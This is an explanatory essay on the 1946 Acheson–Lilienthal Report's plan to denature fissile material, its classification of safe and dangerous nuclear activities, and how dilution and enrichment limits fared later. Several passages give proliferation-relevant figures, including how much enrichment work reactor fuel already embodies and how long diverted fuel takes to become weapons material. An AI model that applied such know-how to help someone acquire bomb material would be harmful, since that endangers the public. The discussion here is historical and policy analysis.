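# Denaturing Fissile Material in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report: A Failed Technical Premise and Its Lessons for AI Governance

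## The 1946 plan and the atomic science behind it

Denaturing, in nuclear policy, means mixing uranium or plutonium with another form of the same element so that the mixture still fuels a reactor but does not readily make a bomb. The idea became public in March 1946 with the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, in which five consultants to the US State Department proposed putting atomic energy under international control. They wanted an international body to run every activity that could lead to a bomb and individual nations to run the rest. They relied on denaturing for some of the national activities, notably power stations. The technique turned out to work for uranium, though a determined state can undo it, but not for plutonium. People who design controls on artificial intelligence now also have to base legal distinctions on technical knowledge that is still new, and some of them have looked to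 the 1946 plans for guidance.

### Who wrote the report, and what for

On 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. They argued that the bomb's destructive power was unprecedented, that no adequate military defence against it existed, and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. The next month, the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, recounts that the General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. The American delegate would need a proposal to present to it.

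Secretary of State James Byrnes had already appointed a committee on 7 January to do the preparatory work, with his Under Secretary, Dean Acheson, as chairman. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, both senior scientific advisers to the government; General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. Byrnes had asked them only about "controls and safeguards". At their first meeting, on 14 January, the members decided that nobody could judge safeguards apart from the plan they belonged to. On 23 January they appointed a board of consultants to study the facts and draft proposals.

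David Lilienthal, who led the board, was chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was its only physicist. The other three members came from industry: Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a vice president of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne was a vice president of General Electric. Thomas and Winne had worked on the Manhattan Project. The board followed Oppenheimer's lead on the plan's central idea, according to *Negotiating International Control*, an official Department of Energy history. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls Oppenheimer the report's primary author.

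The board first met on the day it was appointed and worked almost full time for more than seven weeks. Its members toured Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They wrote in the introduction to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that they had expected only to list some alternatives, with the strengths and limits of each, and were surprised to end up unanimous. Acheson's committee saw a first draft around 7 March and debated it with them. The final text, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is dated 16 March. It was published on 28 March, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Department of State, 1946), a press release of 9 April that now goes by the report's popular name.

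Byrnes published the report as a basis for discussion, not as American policy, and the board called it "a place to begin". Secrecy rules kept some of the supporting facts out of print, so outside readers had to take part of the technical case on trust, including the case for denaturing.

### Isotopes, reactors and bomb material

The nucleus of an atom contains protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are its isotopes. Isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions because chemistry depends on the electrons around the nucleus, whose number matches the number of protons. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons.

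When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Material that can sustain a chain reaction is fissile (the board's word was "fissionable"). Uranium-238 cannot sustain one by itself. A reactor, or "pile" in the language of 1946, holds the chain reaction at a steady rate and gives off heat, while a bomb lets it multiply in a tiny fraction of a second.

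Uranium-238 can also turn into plutonium, which causes much of the later trouble. Inside a reactor, some uranium-238 nuclei absorb spare neutrons and over the following days become plutonium-239, which is fissile. Plutonium is a different element from uranium and is almost absent from nature. Any reactor that contains uranium-238 makes plutonium as it runs, whatever the owner's purpose.

There are two routes to bomb material. The first is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 by separating it from uranium-238. Ordinary chemistry can't separate the two, as twelve Manhattan Project scientists explained in the statement that the Department of State released that April. Separation needs plants like those at Oak Ridge, which Barnard and colleagues described as huge and as using enormous amounts of power, though they added that no law of nature required such plants to stay that way.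 The second route is to make plutonium in a reactor. Because plutonium differs chemically from uranium, a chemical plant can extract it from the used fuel, a step now called reprocessing. The United States made its wartime plutonium this way at Hanford, in Washington State.

Thorium, a metal somewhat more common than uranium, cannot start a chain reaction, but it can also yield an atomic explosive in a reactor that already has uranium. The board wrote this without naming the explosive. Wu explains that it was still secret that neutrons turn thorium into fissionable uranium-233.

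Most of these steps serve a power station as well as they serve an arsenal:

| Step | Peaceful use | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Raw material for reactor fuel | Raw material for uranium-235 and plutonium |
| Enrichment | Uranium-235 for reactors | Uranium-235 for bombs |
| Running a reactor | Heat, electricity, radioactive materials for research and medicine | Plutonium |
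| Reprocessing | Plutonium as new reactor fuel | Plutonium for bombs |
| Making the weapon | None | The bomb itself |

In 1946 the peaceful column was partly a forecast, because no power reactor existed and the Hanford reactors did not run hot enough to generate electricity. But the overlap was not in dispute. A technical committee of the UN commission reached the same finding later that year, relying mostly on American information.

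### Why the board rejected reliance on inspection

Most early proposals called for roughly the same system, which would outlaw the bomb, let each nation develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and send international inspectors to check that the work stayed peaceful. The board also started with this approach but concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security.

Under a treaty that allows reactors for heat and power but forbids bombs, a country could legally run a plutonium-producing reactor, extract the plutonium in a chemical plant, and keep it. Only the country's purpose could be illegal, and inspectors cannot measure purpose. Until the last step toward a bomb, a government that meant to cheat would look much the same as one that did not.

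The inspectors would also have an enormous amount to watch. Barnard and his colleagues on the board held that every stage on every route needed some control, since no single checkpoint could be reliable enough. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, a type of enrichment plant then operating at Oak Ridge. The inspectors would check accounts and instruments, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where a country's scientists, and probably its students, worked. The board did not explain how the figure of 300 was reached and gave no total for a whole country, so it is better taken as an illustration than as a careful estimate. It may well have come from people who knew the plants, though, because the board drew on a Manhattan Project committee on inspection whose chairman, Manson Benedict, had helped design the Oak Ridge diffusion plant.

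Having many inspectors would not be enough, because the science was advancing. Inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and an operator who meant to cheat would keep new discoveries secret. An agency that only policed would therefore fall behind the people it was policing. The board also doubted that such an agency could recruit able scientists, because the work would consist largely of auditing and looking for bad faith, which offered them "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

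Even so, the board gave politics more weight than all this. It expected nations to compete for uranium, which was valuable in peace and critical in war, more fiercely than they competed for oil. Each would suspect the others of hiding something, and so would have a reason to start a secret programme of its own as insurance. Inspection would make relations worse, because each pointed question from a foreign inspector would challenge the host nation's good faith in front of its own citizens. On this view, a treaty that left the dangerous plants in national hands would create pressure to break it.

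This is a forecast about how governments behave, and a reader can accept the technical points without accepting all of it. Wu reports that Conant and Groves thought the draft played down inspection too much, and that Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal agreed to changes, but its tone on inspection stayed negative. The board still called inspection a vital component of any system, but objected to making it the only safeguard over plants that nations owned. Governments later settled for something fairly close to what the board had rejected. Summerscales notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which dates from 1957, concentrates on oversight and does not own the industry.

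### Ownership as an alarm

The board proposed changing what counted as a violation. The third part of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. The Authority would also run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants, the plutonium-producing reactors and the plants that extract the plutonium, and do the research on atomic explosives. No nation or company could lawfully do any of these things for itself.

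Under that rule, any uranium mine the Authority did not open is a breach, so an inspector who finds one no longer has to determine what the ore is for. The board wrote that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". In the chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on international rivalry, it called such a mine a "red light" and reasoned that building a plutonium-producing reactor would likewise be illegal, whatever use the builder claimed for it.

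Ownership removes any argument about a mine once somebody has seen it, but it does not make a hidden mine easier to spot. The board conceded that camouflage or a remote site could make a single illegal plant much harder to find. It argued, however, that a bomb programme big enough to matter needs the whole chain from mine to weapon, and that an undertaking of that size, with so many difficult and distinctive parts, should be impossible to hide. Discovering any one part would be enough to expose the breach. Discovery at the mine would also give other nations the longest warning time, meaning the interval between a visible breach and the first usable weapon.

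Some inspection would remain, mostly of raw materials. The Authority's geologists would survey the world's uranium and thorium and keep a right to return. The board tentatively suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the nation concerned to grant access.

A government might instead seize an Authority plant on its own soil. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, but it would also give the government a working plant. The board therefore wanted plants and stockpiles distributed among nations to keep a strategic balance.

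The word "Development" in the Authority's name was deliberate. An organisation that designed reactors and looked for ore would attract better people than a police force, and its staff would learn about new techniques early. It could also make choices that kept its work easy to check. It might leave a deposit in the ground because the output would be too hard to audit, or choose one method of separating isotopes over another because it was easier to audit.

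The plan did not specify what should happen to a nation that set off the alarm. The Department of Energy history attributes this omission to a wish not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch added penalties to the revised version he took to the United Nations in June.

### Why the Authority could not own everything

Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning favours giving the Authority the entire field, because any reactor in national hands would then be a warning sign. The board considered such a monopoly but rejected it, writing in the chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on safe and dangerous activities that it "would be hard to live under". People would resent the restrictions and might in time stop supporting their security purpose. American industry would have to change many of its practices for the worse. Some of the irritation, suspicion and deceit that the board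 expected from an inspection system would return in a milder form. The board also worried that the Authority, with no competent scientists outside it, could become inbred and over-centralised.

The board acknowledged that responsible people had suggested giving up atomic energy altogether, which would have avoided the problem. It answered that policing cannot eliminate curiosity and that the benefits of atomic energy were real. A wartime panel of Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Oppenheimer had predicted demonstration power plants within a few years. The panel thought atomic energy would probably be more valuable as a research tool than as a source of power, and it hoped for advances in treating cancer.

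So the board needed a class of work that it could leave to nations and companies. With a minimum of supervision, and whatever the operators intended, the work had to be "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons". Small quantities of radioactive material for hospitals and laboratories could meet that standard. A power reactor was much harder to include because it runs on fissile material, which a bomb also needs, and makes more if it contains uranium-238. Nations could have their own power industry only if someone found a way to make the fuel itself unfit for a bomb.

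## How the report separated safe activities from dangerous ones

Barnard and colleagues drew the line between safe and dangerous work in a chapter of about five pages. They started from what a bomb-maker needs, looked for properties that would stop an activity from supplying it, and then listed three safe activities and four dangerous ones. They wrote that the line could be useful "without being completely sharp or fixed for all time".

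### Three problems for a bomb-maker

A country that wants atomic weapons has to get the raw materials, turn them into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and make weapons from that material. The board called an activity dangerous if it provided a way to do any one of these things, either as it stood or after "subtle alterations".

The board classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of the problems of making a bomb. Uranium mining was dangerous because it supplies the raw material, even though a mine's owner would still need reactors or enrichment plants and then a weapons works. A weapons works was dangerous even if somebody else controlled the fissile material. If the board had restricted only activities that could produce a bomb by themselves, it would have restricted hardly any, and a country could have legally built everything it needed for a bomb, one activity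 at a time.

The phrase about alterations puts more activities in the dangerous class. A power station counts as dangerous from the day it opens if minor changes would let its operators make bomb material, even if nobody ever makes those changes.

If this test were applied strictly, every reactor would count as dangerous, even a small research reactor. The board based its exceptions on the quantity of fissile material and on whether it was denatured.

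### Small quantities and denatured material

Under the exception for quantity, the board did not consider an amount of material dangerous if it was small compared with what a weapon needs, or a plant dangerous if its output was small by the same measure. The chapter gives no figure for either limit.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* states that denatured uranium-235 and plutonium "do not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives" but still serve peaceful uses with no essential loss. The material would be "unusable by any methods we now know for effective atomic explosives" unless somebody removed the denaturant, the isotope added to make it unsuitable for weapons. The board thought it "dubious" that more ingenious weapons could use the material with the denaturant still in it, and developing them would certainly take a very large scientific and technical effort. The denaturant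 could be removed from both uranium and plutonium, but this required complex installations (smaller than Oak Ridge or Hanford) and considerable engineering skill.

This is much weaker than a claim that denatured material cannot explode. A country could still separate the isotopes, invent a better weapon, or settle for a poor one, since the board had ruled out only "effective" weapons. Right after calling better methods dubious, the board conceded that developments which did not look impossible in principle "might alter the situation". The two statements are compatible, but they leave a wide range of odds open, and a reader without access to the secret data could not narrow it. The board also made the same claim for uranium and plutonium, and it turned out to hold much better for uranium.

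The barrier's effectiveness depended on who was trying to make weapons. In *Atomic Explosives*, Oppenheimer (1946) granted that the differences between reactor fuel and bomb material could keep a group of individuals from making weapons and might slow a nation otherwise shut out of atomic energy. He thought the deterrent would be very slight for nations already active in the field. A nation licensed to run power reactors under the board's plan would fall between these two kinds of nation, since it would have experienced engineers but no lawful enrichment or plutonium plants.

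The board combined quantity and denaturing into one criterion, which fits in a small table:

| | Too little material for a bomb | Enough material for a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **Denatured** | Safe | Possibly safe, with some supervision |
| **Not denatured** | Possibly safe, with some supervision | Dangerous |

An installation belongs in the "safe" box only if it does not itself make large quantities of suitable material. The bottom row also covers material that is "not necessarily denatured", so a large plant that could make bomb material is dangerous even if it normally makes something else. The Authority's own reactors for making denatured plutonium are an example. In its chapter on the Authority's functions, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* ranks such production plants as perhaps the most dangerous operations of all.

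### The seven activities

Using radioactive tracers was the clearest example of a safe activity. A tracer is a small amount of radioactive material that a researcher can follow by its radiation through, for example, a patient's body or an industrial process. Tracers do not help anyone build a bomb, and the board saw no safety reason to limit their use. Separating and purifying these materials takes complicated chemistry but does not threaten security, so the board wanted nations and companies to do it.

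The report next considered small reactors, which would run on denatured uranium-235 or plutonium at low power. They would give scientists more intense neutrons and gamma rays than any other source, and they could make radioactive materials that decay too quickly to ship from a distant plant. Such a reactor might make new fissile material, but the board answered that at low power it could never make a militarily significant amount. Its owner might also take the fuel. The board relied on small quantities and denaturing together to address this risk, reasoning that each reactor would hold little fuel and that even the combined fuel of many would offer no practical way to make a weapon.

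The board wrote that the new material produced by a dozen or more research reactors in one country would pose no real danger, but it gave no production rate. According to Nuclear Policy 101's lecture notes, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), such a reactor would need about a decade or more to make enough plutonium for a bomb. That figure fits the board's reasoning but does not come from the report's chapter on safe activities.

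The last entry on the board's list of safe activities was the large power reactor, which it called "more marginal from the standpoint of safety". The board had in mind outputs from 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, so these reactors were too large for the small-quantities exception. They would run on denatured fuel and contain no other uranium or thorium, so they would use up fissile material without making more. Someone would have to check that the operators did not replace the inert parts of the structure with uranium or thorium, and the board suggested making those parts of iron or lead and fixing them permanently in place. The Authority would approve the design, keep ownership of the fuel and lease it out. It would also send engineers on frequent visits, mainly to give technical advice, and the board expected them to learn more from these visits than formal inspectors would.

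To turn such a reactor's fuel into bombs, a government would have to:

- shut the reactor down;
- clean the fuel of fission products, the radioactive fragments that splitting nuclei leave behind;
- separate the fissile material from its denaturant;
- set up plants to make the weapons.

The board thought it might take "some two or three years" before the fuel from one reactor yielded a small number of weapons. It did not divide the time among the steps. Isotope separation probably accounts for most of it, because the twelve Manhattan Project scientists who commented on denaturing in April, in the press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, allowed one to three years for building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants already existed, they expected a delay of only some months. So the board's figure assumes a government that starts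 from nothing on the day it seizes the fuel. One that had secretly built a separation plant and a weapons works beforehand would be much quicker. (The board would have answered that plants like these are hard to hide.)

The denaturant for uranium-235 is uranium-238, so a power reactor running on denatured uranium would make some plutonium from its own fuel, with nothing added. The chapter does not discuss this. Nuclear Policy 101 says the board believed the new plutonium would contain too much denaturant to be useful in weapons. That is plausible, since the board did expect the Authority's large reactors to produce denatured plutonium, but it would mean that the safety of even uranium-fuelled reactors depended partly on denaturing plutonium. Nuclear Policy 101 also lists natural uranium among the board's safe materials. That is harder to accept, because the board reserved uranium refining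 to the Authority and wanted licensed power reactors to have no place to insert extra uranium.

The remaining four activities were dangerous, and the board spent less time on them. Prospecting, mining and refining uranium supply the raw materials for a bomb. Thorium came under the same heading "to a lesser extent", because a bomb-maker cannot use it without uranium. The board wanted rules for thorium mainly in case some uranium escaped control, since a cheat could use thorium to get far more out of that uranium.

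The board's list of dangerous activities included enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors, and the chemical plants that extract the plutonium, because these supply fissile material. The entry on enrichment covered only "any methods now known to us", so someone would have to rule on each new method. The entry on plutonium was awkward because the same reactors could generate power, so a nation that gave them up would give up electricity as well as bomb material.

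The last item on the list is research and development in atomic explosives. Making bombs is not listed, although it plainly meets the test for a dangerous activity, probably because no nation could lawfully own atomic weapons once the plan was in full operation. The board wanted research to continue, however. It wrote that the art of atomic weapons was in its infancy and that ignorance of what was possible was itself a danger. A ban on further study would be hard to enforce, and leaving it to rival nations was no better, so the board gave the work to the Authority. This mattered for denaturing because the Authority would both keep the list and do the research most likely to show whether denatured material could be made to explode after all.

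### A kilowatt for a kilowatt

Nations could not make the fuel for their safe reactors, because every plant that makes it is dangerous. The board estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would need about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactor that made its fuel.

Suppose a country runs a safe reactor of 500,000 kilowatts. To keep it supplied, the Authority must run about 500,000 kilowatts of plutonium-producing reactors somewhere in the world. The proportion is the same at any scale, so about half of all atomic power would be an international monopoly and about half would be open to nations and companies.

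The board did not derive the ratio, but a rough count of neutrons gives something close to it. Each fission in a production reactor releases two or three neutrons. One has to keep the chain reaction going and some are lost, leaving very roughly one to make a plutonium nucleus. That nucleus later splits in the safe reactor and releases about as much energy as the original fission. If each fission yielded only 0.8 of a plutonium nucleus on average, the nations' share would be 0.8 divided by 1.8, or about 44%. The ratio does not apply to fuel from enrichment plants, which consume power and generate none.

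Consumers would still receive the Authority's half of the power. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*'s chapter on organisation and policies suggests that the Authority could hand over electricity at the plant, or deliver steam and leave the generators to the host nation. The split determined who would own and run the reactors and, to a large extent, where they would stand. Strategy would determine the sites of the dangerous plants, but the Authority might place safe reactors by competitive bidding, in which a country with little coal, oil or water power could outbid one that had plenty.

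The board saw no prospect of licensing power reactors for several years, because the Authority first had to build up a stock of denatured fuel. The board thought the delay fortunate, since engineers could use the time to study how to supervise the reactors.

### The list without denaturing

Now suppose that denaturing gives no protection at all, while everything else in the chapter is correct. (This is harsher than what happened, since diluting uranium does work up to a point.) The board's own test and criterion then give these results:

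| Activity | The board's class | Class without denaturing | Ground for the new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers | Safe | Safe | No help in making a bomb |
| Small reactors | Safe | Probably safe, with supervision | Low power, little fuel in each |
| Large power reactors | Safe, but marginal | Dangerous | Enough fuel for a few bombs |
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Dangerous | Dangerous | Raw materials |
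| Enrichment | Dangerous | Dangerous | Fissile material |
| Plutonium-producing reactors and extraction plants | Dangerous | Dangerous | Fissile material |
| Explosives research | Dangerous | Dangerous | Making the weapon |

Small reactors still count as safe without denaturing, mostly because their low power limits how much fissile material they make and no single one holds enough fuel for a weapon. But the assurance about combining the fuel of many reactors fails, because only denaturing made the total harmless. A dozen research reactors in one country might together hold enough fuel for a bomb. As owner of the fuel, the Authority could fairly easily limit the total it leased to any one country, but this would mean fewer reactors.

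Large power reactors have no such remedy. Some obstacles to diversion remain, since the used fuel is radioactive, its quantity is limited, and shutting down a power station is conspicuous. But diversion no longer involves the slow step. In its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the UN Atomic Energy Commission judged that secret bomb-making from diverted nuclear fuel would be extremely hard to discover, because it could be done in fairly small, easily concealed installations. For the same reason, it ranked seizing concentrated fuel as more serious than seizing a fuel-producing plant or a mine. The Commission added that if denaturing proved feasible and effective, a diverter would still need large plants and appreciable time. Denaturing was valuable because other countries would have some chance of seeing those plants.

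The board never estimated the delay for ordinary, undenatured reactor fuel. Nuclear Policy 101 puts the time to insert weapons-usable material into a bomb at hours or days. This is a worst case because it assumes the government already has the rest of the weapon ready, but a government planning a seizure would have strong reason to prepare it first.

Without denaturing, a national power station is full of bomb material, and the board had already refused to rely on inspectors at plants like that. It could not have let supervision substitute for denaturing without giving up its main reason for proposing an Authority.

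Denaturing also had a smaller part in protecting the Authority's own property. The board wanted stockpiles denatured or kept at low concentrations "so far as practicable", and it expected a government that seized Authority facilities to need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. This estimate is shorter than the one for a power reactor's fuel, even though it covers more weapons, presumably because the seized facilities would include plants that could make bomb material. The estimate also depended on keeping stocks small and spreading them among countries. It is less reliable without denaturing, but the board did not publish enough to calculate by how much.

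Wu concludes that the board's judgement about leaving safe activities to nations relied primarily on denaturing. This is right for power stations, but it overstates the role of denaturing for tracers and for most of the case for small reactors. The dangerous half of the list doesn't depend on denaturing either. Without it, a mine or a plutonium-producing reactor under national control would be just as illegal and just as clear a warning. The April scientists described the role of denaturing more modestly, saying it "may contribute to the range of licensable activities".

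Even so, the range would shrink a great deal. Nations' share of large-scale atomic power would fall from about half to nothing. They could still buy the electricity, but every large reactor would be sited on strategic grounds. The Authority would come close to the full monopoly that the board had said people would find hard to live under. The control system would keep its physical core but lose much of what was meant to make it politically bearable.

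The failure would also have been harder to correct the later it came to light. In the first few years, correcting it would have meant only removing an item from a list, since no national power reactors would exist yet. Later, the Authority would have had to take working power stations away from the governments that ran them. The board asked how anyone could withdraw an activity classed as safe from national hands after a discovery showed it to be dangerous, but left the question to the people who would write the charter.

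## Diluting uranium and what it takes to reverse it

A bomb has to finish its chain reaction before the energy blows the material apart, so there is no time to slow the neutrons down. Fast neutrons split uranium-235 well enough, but when they hit uranium-238 they mostly bounce off and lose energy, or get absorbed. The more uranium-238 there is in the mixture, the fewer neutrons go on to cause another fission, and the more material it takes to keep the reaction growing. Below a certain concentration of uranium-235, no amount of material will keep it growing. A reactor doesn't have this time limit, so its designers can put water or graphite around the fuel to slow the neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that the reaction continues even when nearly all the atoms in the fuel are uranium-238, as in the natural uranium that fueled the Hanford reactors.

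Most power reactors today use fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) states that such fuel cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Above about 6% it can, but the mass needed for a weapon is at first prohibitively large. Physics sets the limit near 6%. Experts disagree about how much higher the enrichment must be for a bomb to be practical, which depends on the quality of the design and how large a device somebody is willing to build. The 1946 board's chapter on safe and dangerous activities gives no concentration for denatured uranium, so its claim that the material was useless for "effective" explosives is sound if the board meant about 4%, but debatable if it meant about 19%.

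Dilution also works on an industrial scale. Under an agreement that ran from 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its nuclear weapons and sold it to the United States for reactor fuel. The agreement is the subject of the Advanced Consortium on Cooperation, Conflict and Complexity's *Steve Fetter Oral History*.

### How much of the work is already done

Dilution destroys no uranium-235, so an enrichment plant can take the uranium-238 out again. The plant also has a head start, because reactor fuel is already more concentrated than natural uranium. Iran Watch's *Iran Moves Closer to a Bomb* puts numbers on this:

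| Uranium-235 content | Uranium-238 atoms for each uranium-235 atom | Share of the work to bomb-grade already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | about 139 | none |
| 3.5% (power reactor fuel) | about 28 | 70% |
| 19.75% (some research reactor fuel) | about 4 | 90% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | about 0.1 | 100% |

Enriching uranium means removing uranium-238. Most of the work comes early because most of the uranium-238 is removed early, as the middle column shows. By 3.5% enrichment the plant has removed about 111 of the 139 uranium-238 atoms, and by 20% it has removed 135. Each remaining atom takes somewhat more work to remove, so the shares of work are lower than the shares of atoms. Other published figures are close to these. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), for example, gives 70% for uranium at 5%. The exact share depends partly on how much uranium-235 the operator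 leaves in the waste.

If an enrichment plant needs ten months to make a given amount of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, it would need about three months to make the same amount from power reactor fuel, and about one month from fuel enriched to just under 20%.

These proportions explain the board's remark that plants for removing the denaturant would not be "of the scale" of Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge had to start from natural uranium, while a government that seized denatured fuel would start from material on which the Atomic Development Authority had already done most of the enrichment. Weaker dilution would have made the fuel more useful to reactor designers but would also have left a government less work to do after seizing it.

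### Centrifuges and warning time

The board estimated that a government would need two or three years to get from diverted fuel to its first few weapons. The board assumed that the government would first have to build a separation plant similar to those then running at Oak Ridge, a project that other countries might notice.

Modern plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium at very high speed so that the heavier uranium-238 moves to the outside. The operator draws it off and enriches the rest further (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). A centrifuge plant uses a small fraction of the electricity that a diffusion plant uses for the same work, and it can be much smaller. The nuclear analyst David Albright, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2010), said the steps from 20% to weapons-grade "are not that big a deal" and thought a relatively small facility could complete them within months.

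Iran later came much closer to weapons-grade uranium. By 2025 it had reportedly stockpiled enough uranium at 60% for nine or ten weapons, and Good Authority, a political science site, estimated that enriching it to weapons grade would take two to three weeks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) described going from 60% to weapons grade as a short technical step, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026).

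The fiftyfold difference between two or three weeks and the board's two or three years overstates the board's error. Iran already had running plants, and the April 1946 panel of scientists had allowed only some months for that case. Iran's material was also far more concentrated than any power reactor fuel. Even with weapons-grade uranium, as Good Authority points out, a country still has to build a working weapon. The centrifuge made the shorter 1946 estimate more likely to apply, because a government could more easily have a plant ready beforehand in secret.

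The loss of visibility probably undermined the board's reasoning more than the loss of time did. Large commercial plants are still conspicuous. Analysts have followed the completion of three in China by satellite, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026). A plant that only has to finish enriching a small stockpile is harder to spot. After American and Israeli forces struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran Watch judged that any further enrichment for weapons was more likely than ever to take place at secret sites. The board was counting on the opposite, though Iran Watch's judgment is an informed guess about one country and is inherently hard to check.

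Diluted fuel therefore protects well against a country that cannot enrich uranium but poorly against one that can. Kemp and colleagues write that only a small handful of countries control the necessary technology, which stops most nations from turning fresh reactor fuel into bomb material. This protection would weaken if more countries acquired enrichment plants, even if the fuel stayed the same. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, accuse the Trump administration of inconsistency for insisting on no enrichment in Iran while appearing to tolerate the spread of the technology elsewhere. The board wanted safe activities to be "physically incapable" of contributing to weapons. Diluted uranium meets that standard only as long as somebody keeps enrichment away from the people who hold the fuel, which the Authority's monopoly was meant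 to do.

### Plutonium from the denaturant

Uranium fuel breeds plutonium from the denaturant, uranium-238, and fuel enriched to 4% uranium-235 contains 24 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. The board was therefore wrong, at least about uranium fuel, to write that large power reactors without additional uranium or thorium "will not produce further fissionable material".

The sentence can be defended in two ways, though neither fully works. The board may have been thinking of the total amount of fissile material, since a reactor of this kind normally uses up more fissile atoms than it makes, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says in the next sentence that operation "will use up the material". But a government that wants a bomb needs fissile material it can extract, even if the total shrinks, and the reactor is replacing uranium-235, which only isotope separation can extract,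 with plutonium, which a chemical plant can extract. Alternatively, the board may have been thinking mainly of plutonium fuel. The sentence is closer to true for that fuel, which need not contain any uranium. It is still not quite true, because plutonium-240, the main denaturant for plutonium, becomes fissile plutonium-241 when it absorbs a neutron.

Used power reactor fuel is about 1% plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A large power station that discharges 20 tonnes of used fuel a year therefore produces roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium in it, many times what the IAEA assumes is enough for a first bomb. For a station of that size, it is hard to accept the Center's conclusion that power reactors are no major threat because a bomb's worth of plutonium would take so long to accumulate. Better reasons for calm are that the plutonium is contained in intensely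 radioactive fuel and that most countries with power reactors have no reprocessing plant.

A government that extracted the plutonium from its used fuel would still need an extraction plant, which it could not own under the board's plan. But unless the plutonium was also unfit for weapons, the government could skip isotope separation, the slow step in the board's estimate of two or three years.

No level of dilution removes both the risk from plutonium and the risk from fresh fuel. More dilution adds more of the isotope that turns into plutonium, while less dilution brings the fresh fuel closer to bomb material. *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (Glaser, 2006) compares fuels from slightly enriched to weapons-grade, counting both the fresh uranium a reactor needs and the plutonium that builds up as it runs, to examine the case that enrichment just under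 20% carries the lowest overall risk. The best level for a research reactor may not be the best for a power reactor, which uses far more fuel.

### How 20% became the dividing line

The idea of denatured uranium outlived the 1946 plan, although the word mostly dropped out of use. Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* traces its later form to 1954. The United States was then preparing to export research reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. The National Security Council wanted their fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", but no official had determined what that meant. Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, used information from Los Alamos to propose limits. He would treat uranium enriched to 10% or less as safe in any quantity, and uranium enriched to between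 10 and 20% as safe only if each country's total holding stayed below a cap. He reasoned that making a weapon from the permitted amount was possible in theory but would "require the utmost ingenuity".

Like the board's 1946 criterion, Hafstad's rule relied on both dilution and small quantity, but it gave numbers where the board had used general terms. Hafstad allowed enrichment as high as 20% to keep the reactors practical. Fuel at that level would need only about 20 to 25% more uranium-235 than the weapons-grade fuel in American research reactors, and he did not expect this to add much expense or make the reactors much less useful.

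The cap soon became impractical. Hafstad had assumed that most customers would want reactors of very low power, but American firms sold bigger ones, and a single one could need almost a country's whole allowance of fuel. In 1958 the United States also gave up the 20% limit and began exporting weapons-grade fuel, almost 18 tons of it by 1978. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, governments became worried about proliferation again. The 20% limit came back for new reactor exports, as IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) recounts, but the cap that had made 20% acceptable in 1954 did not. In 1980 an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle called enrichment of 20% or less a "fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use.

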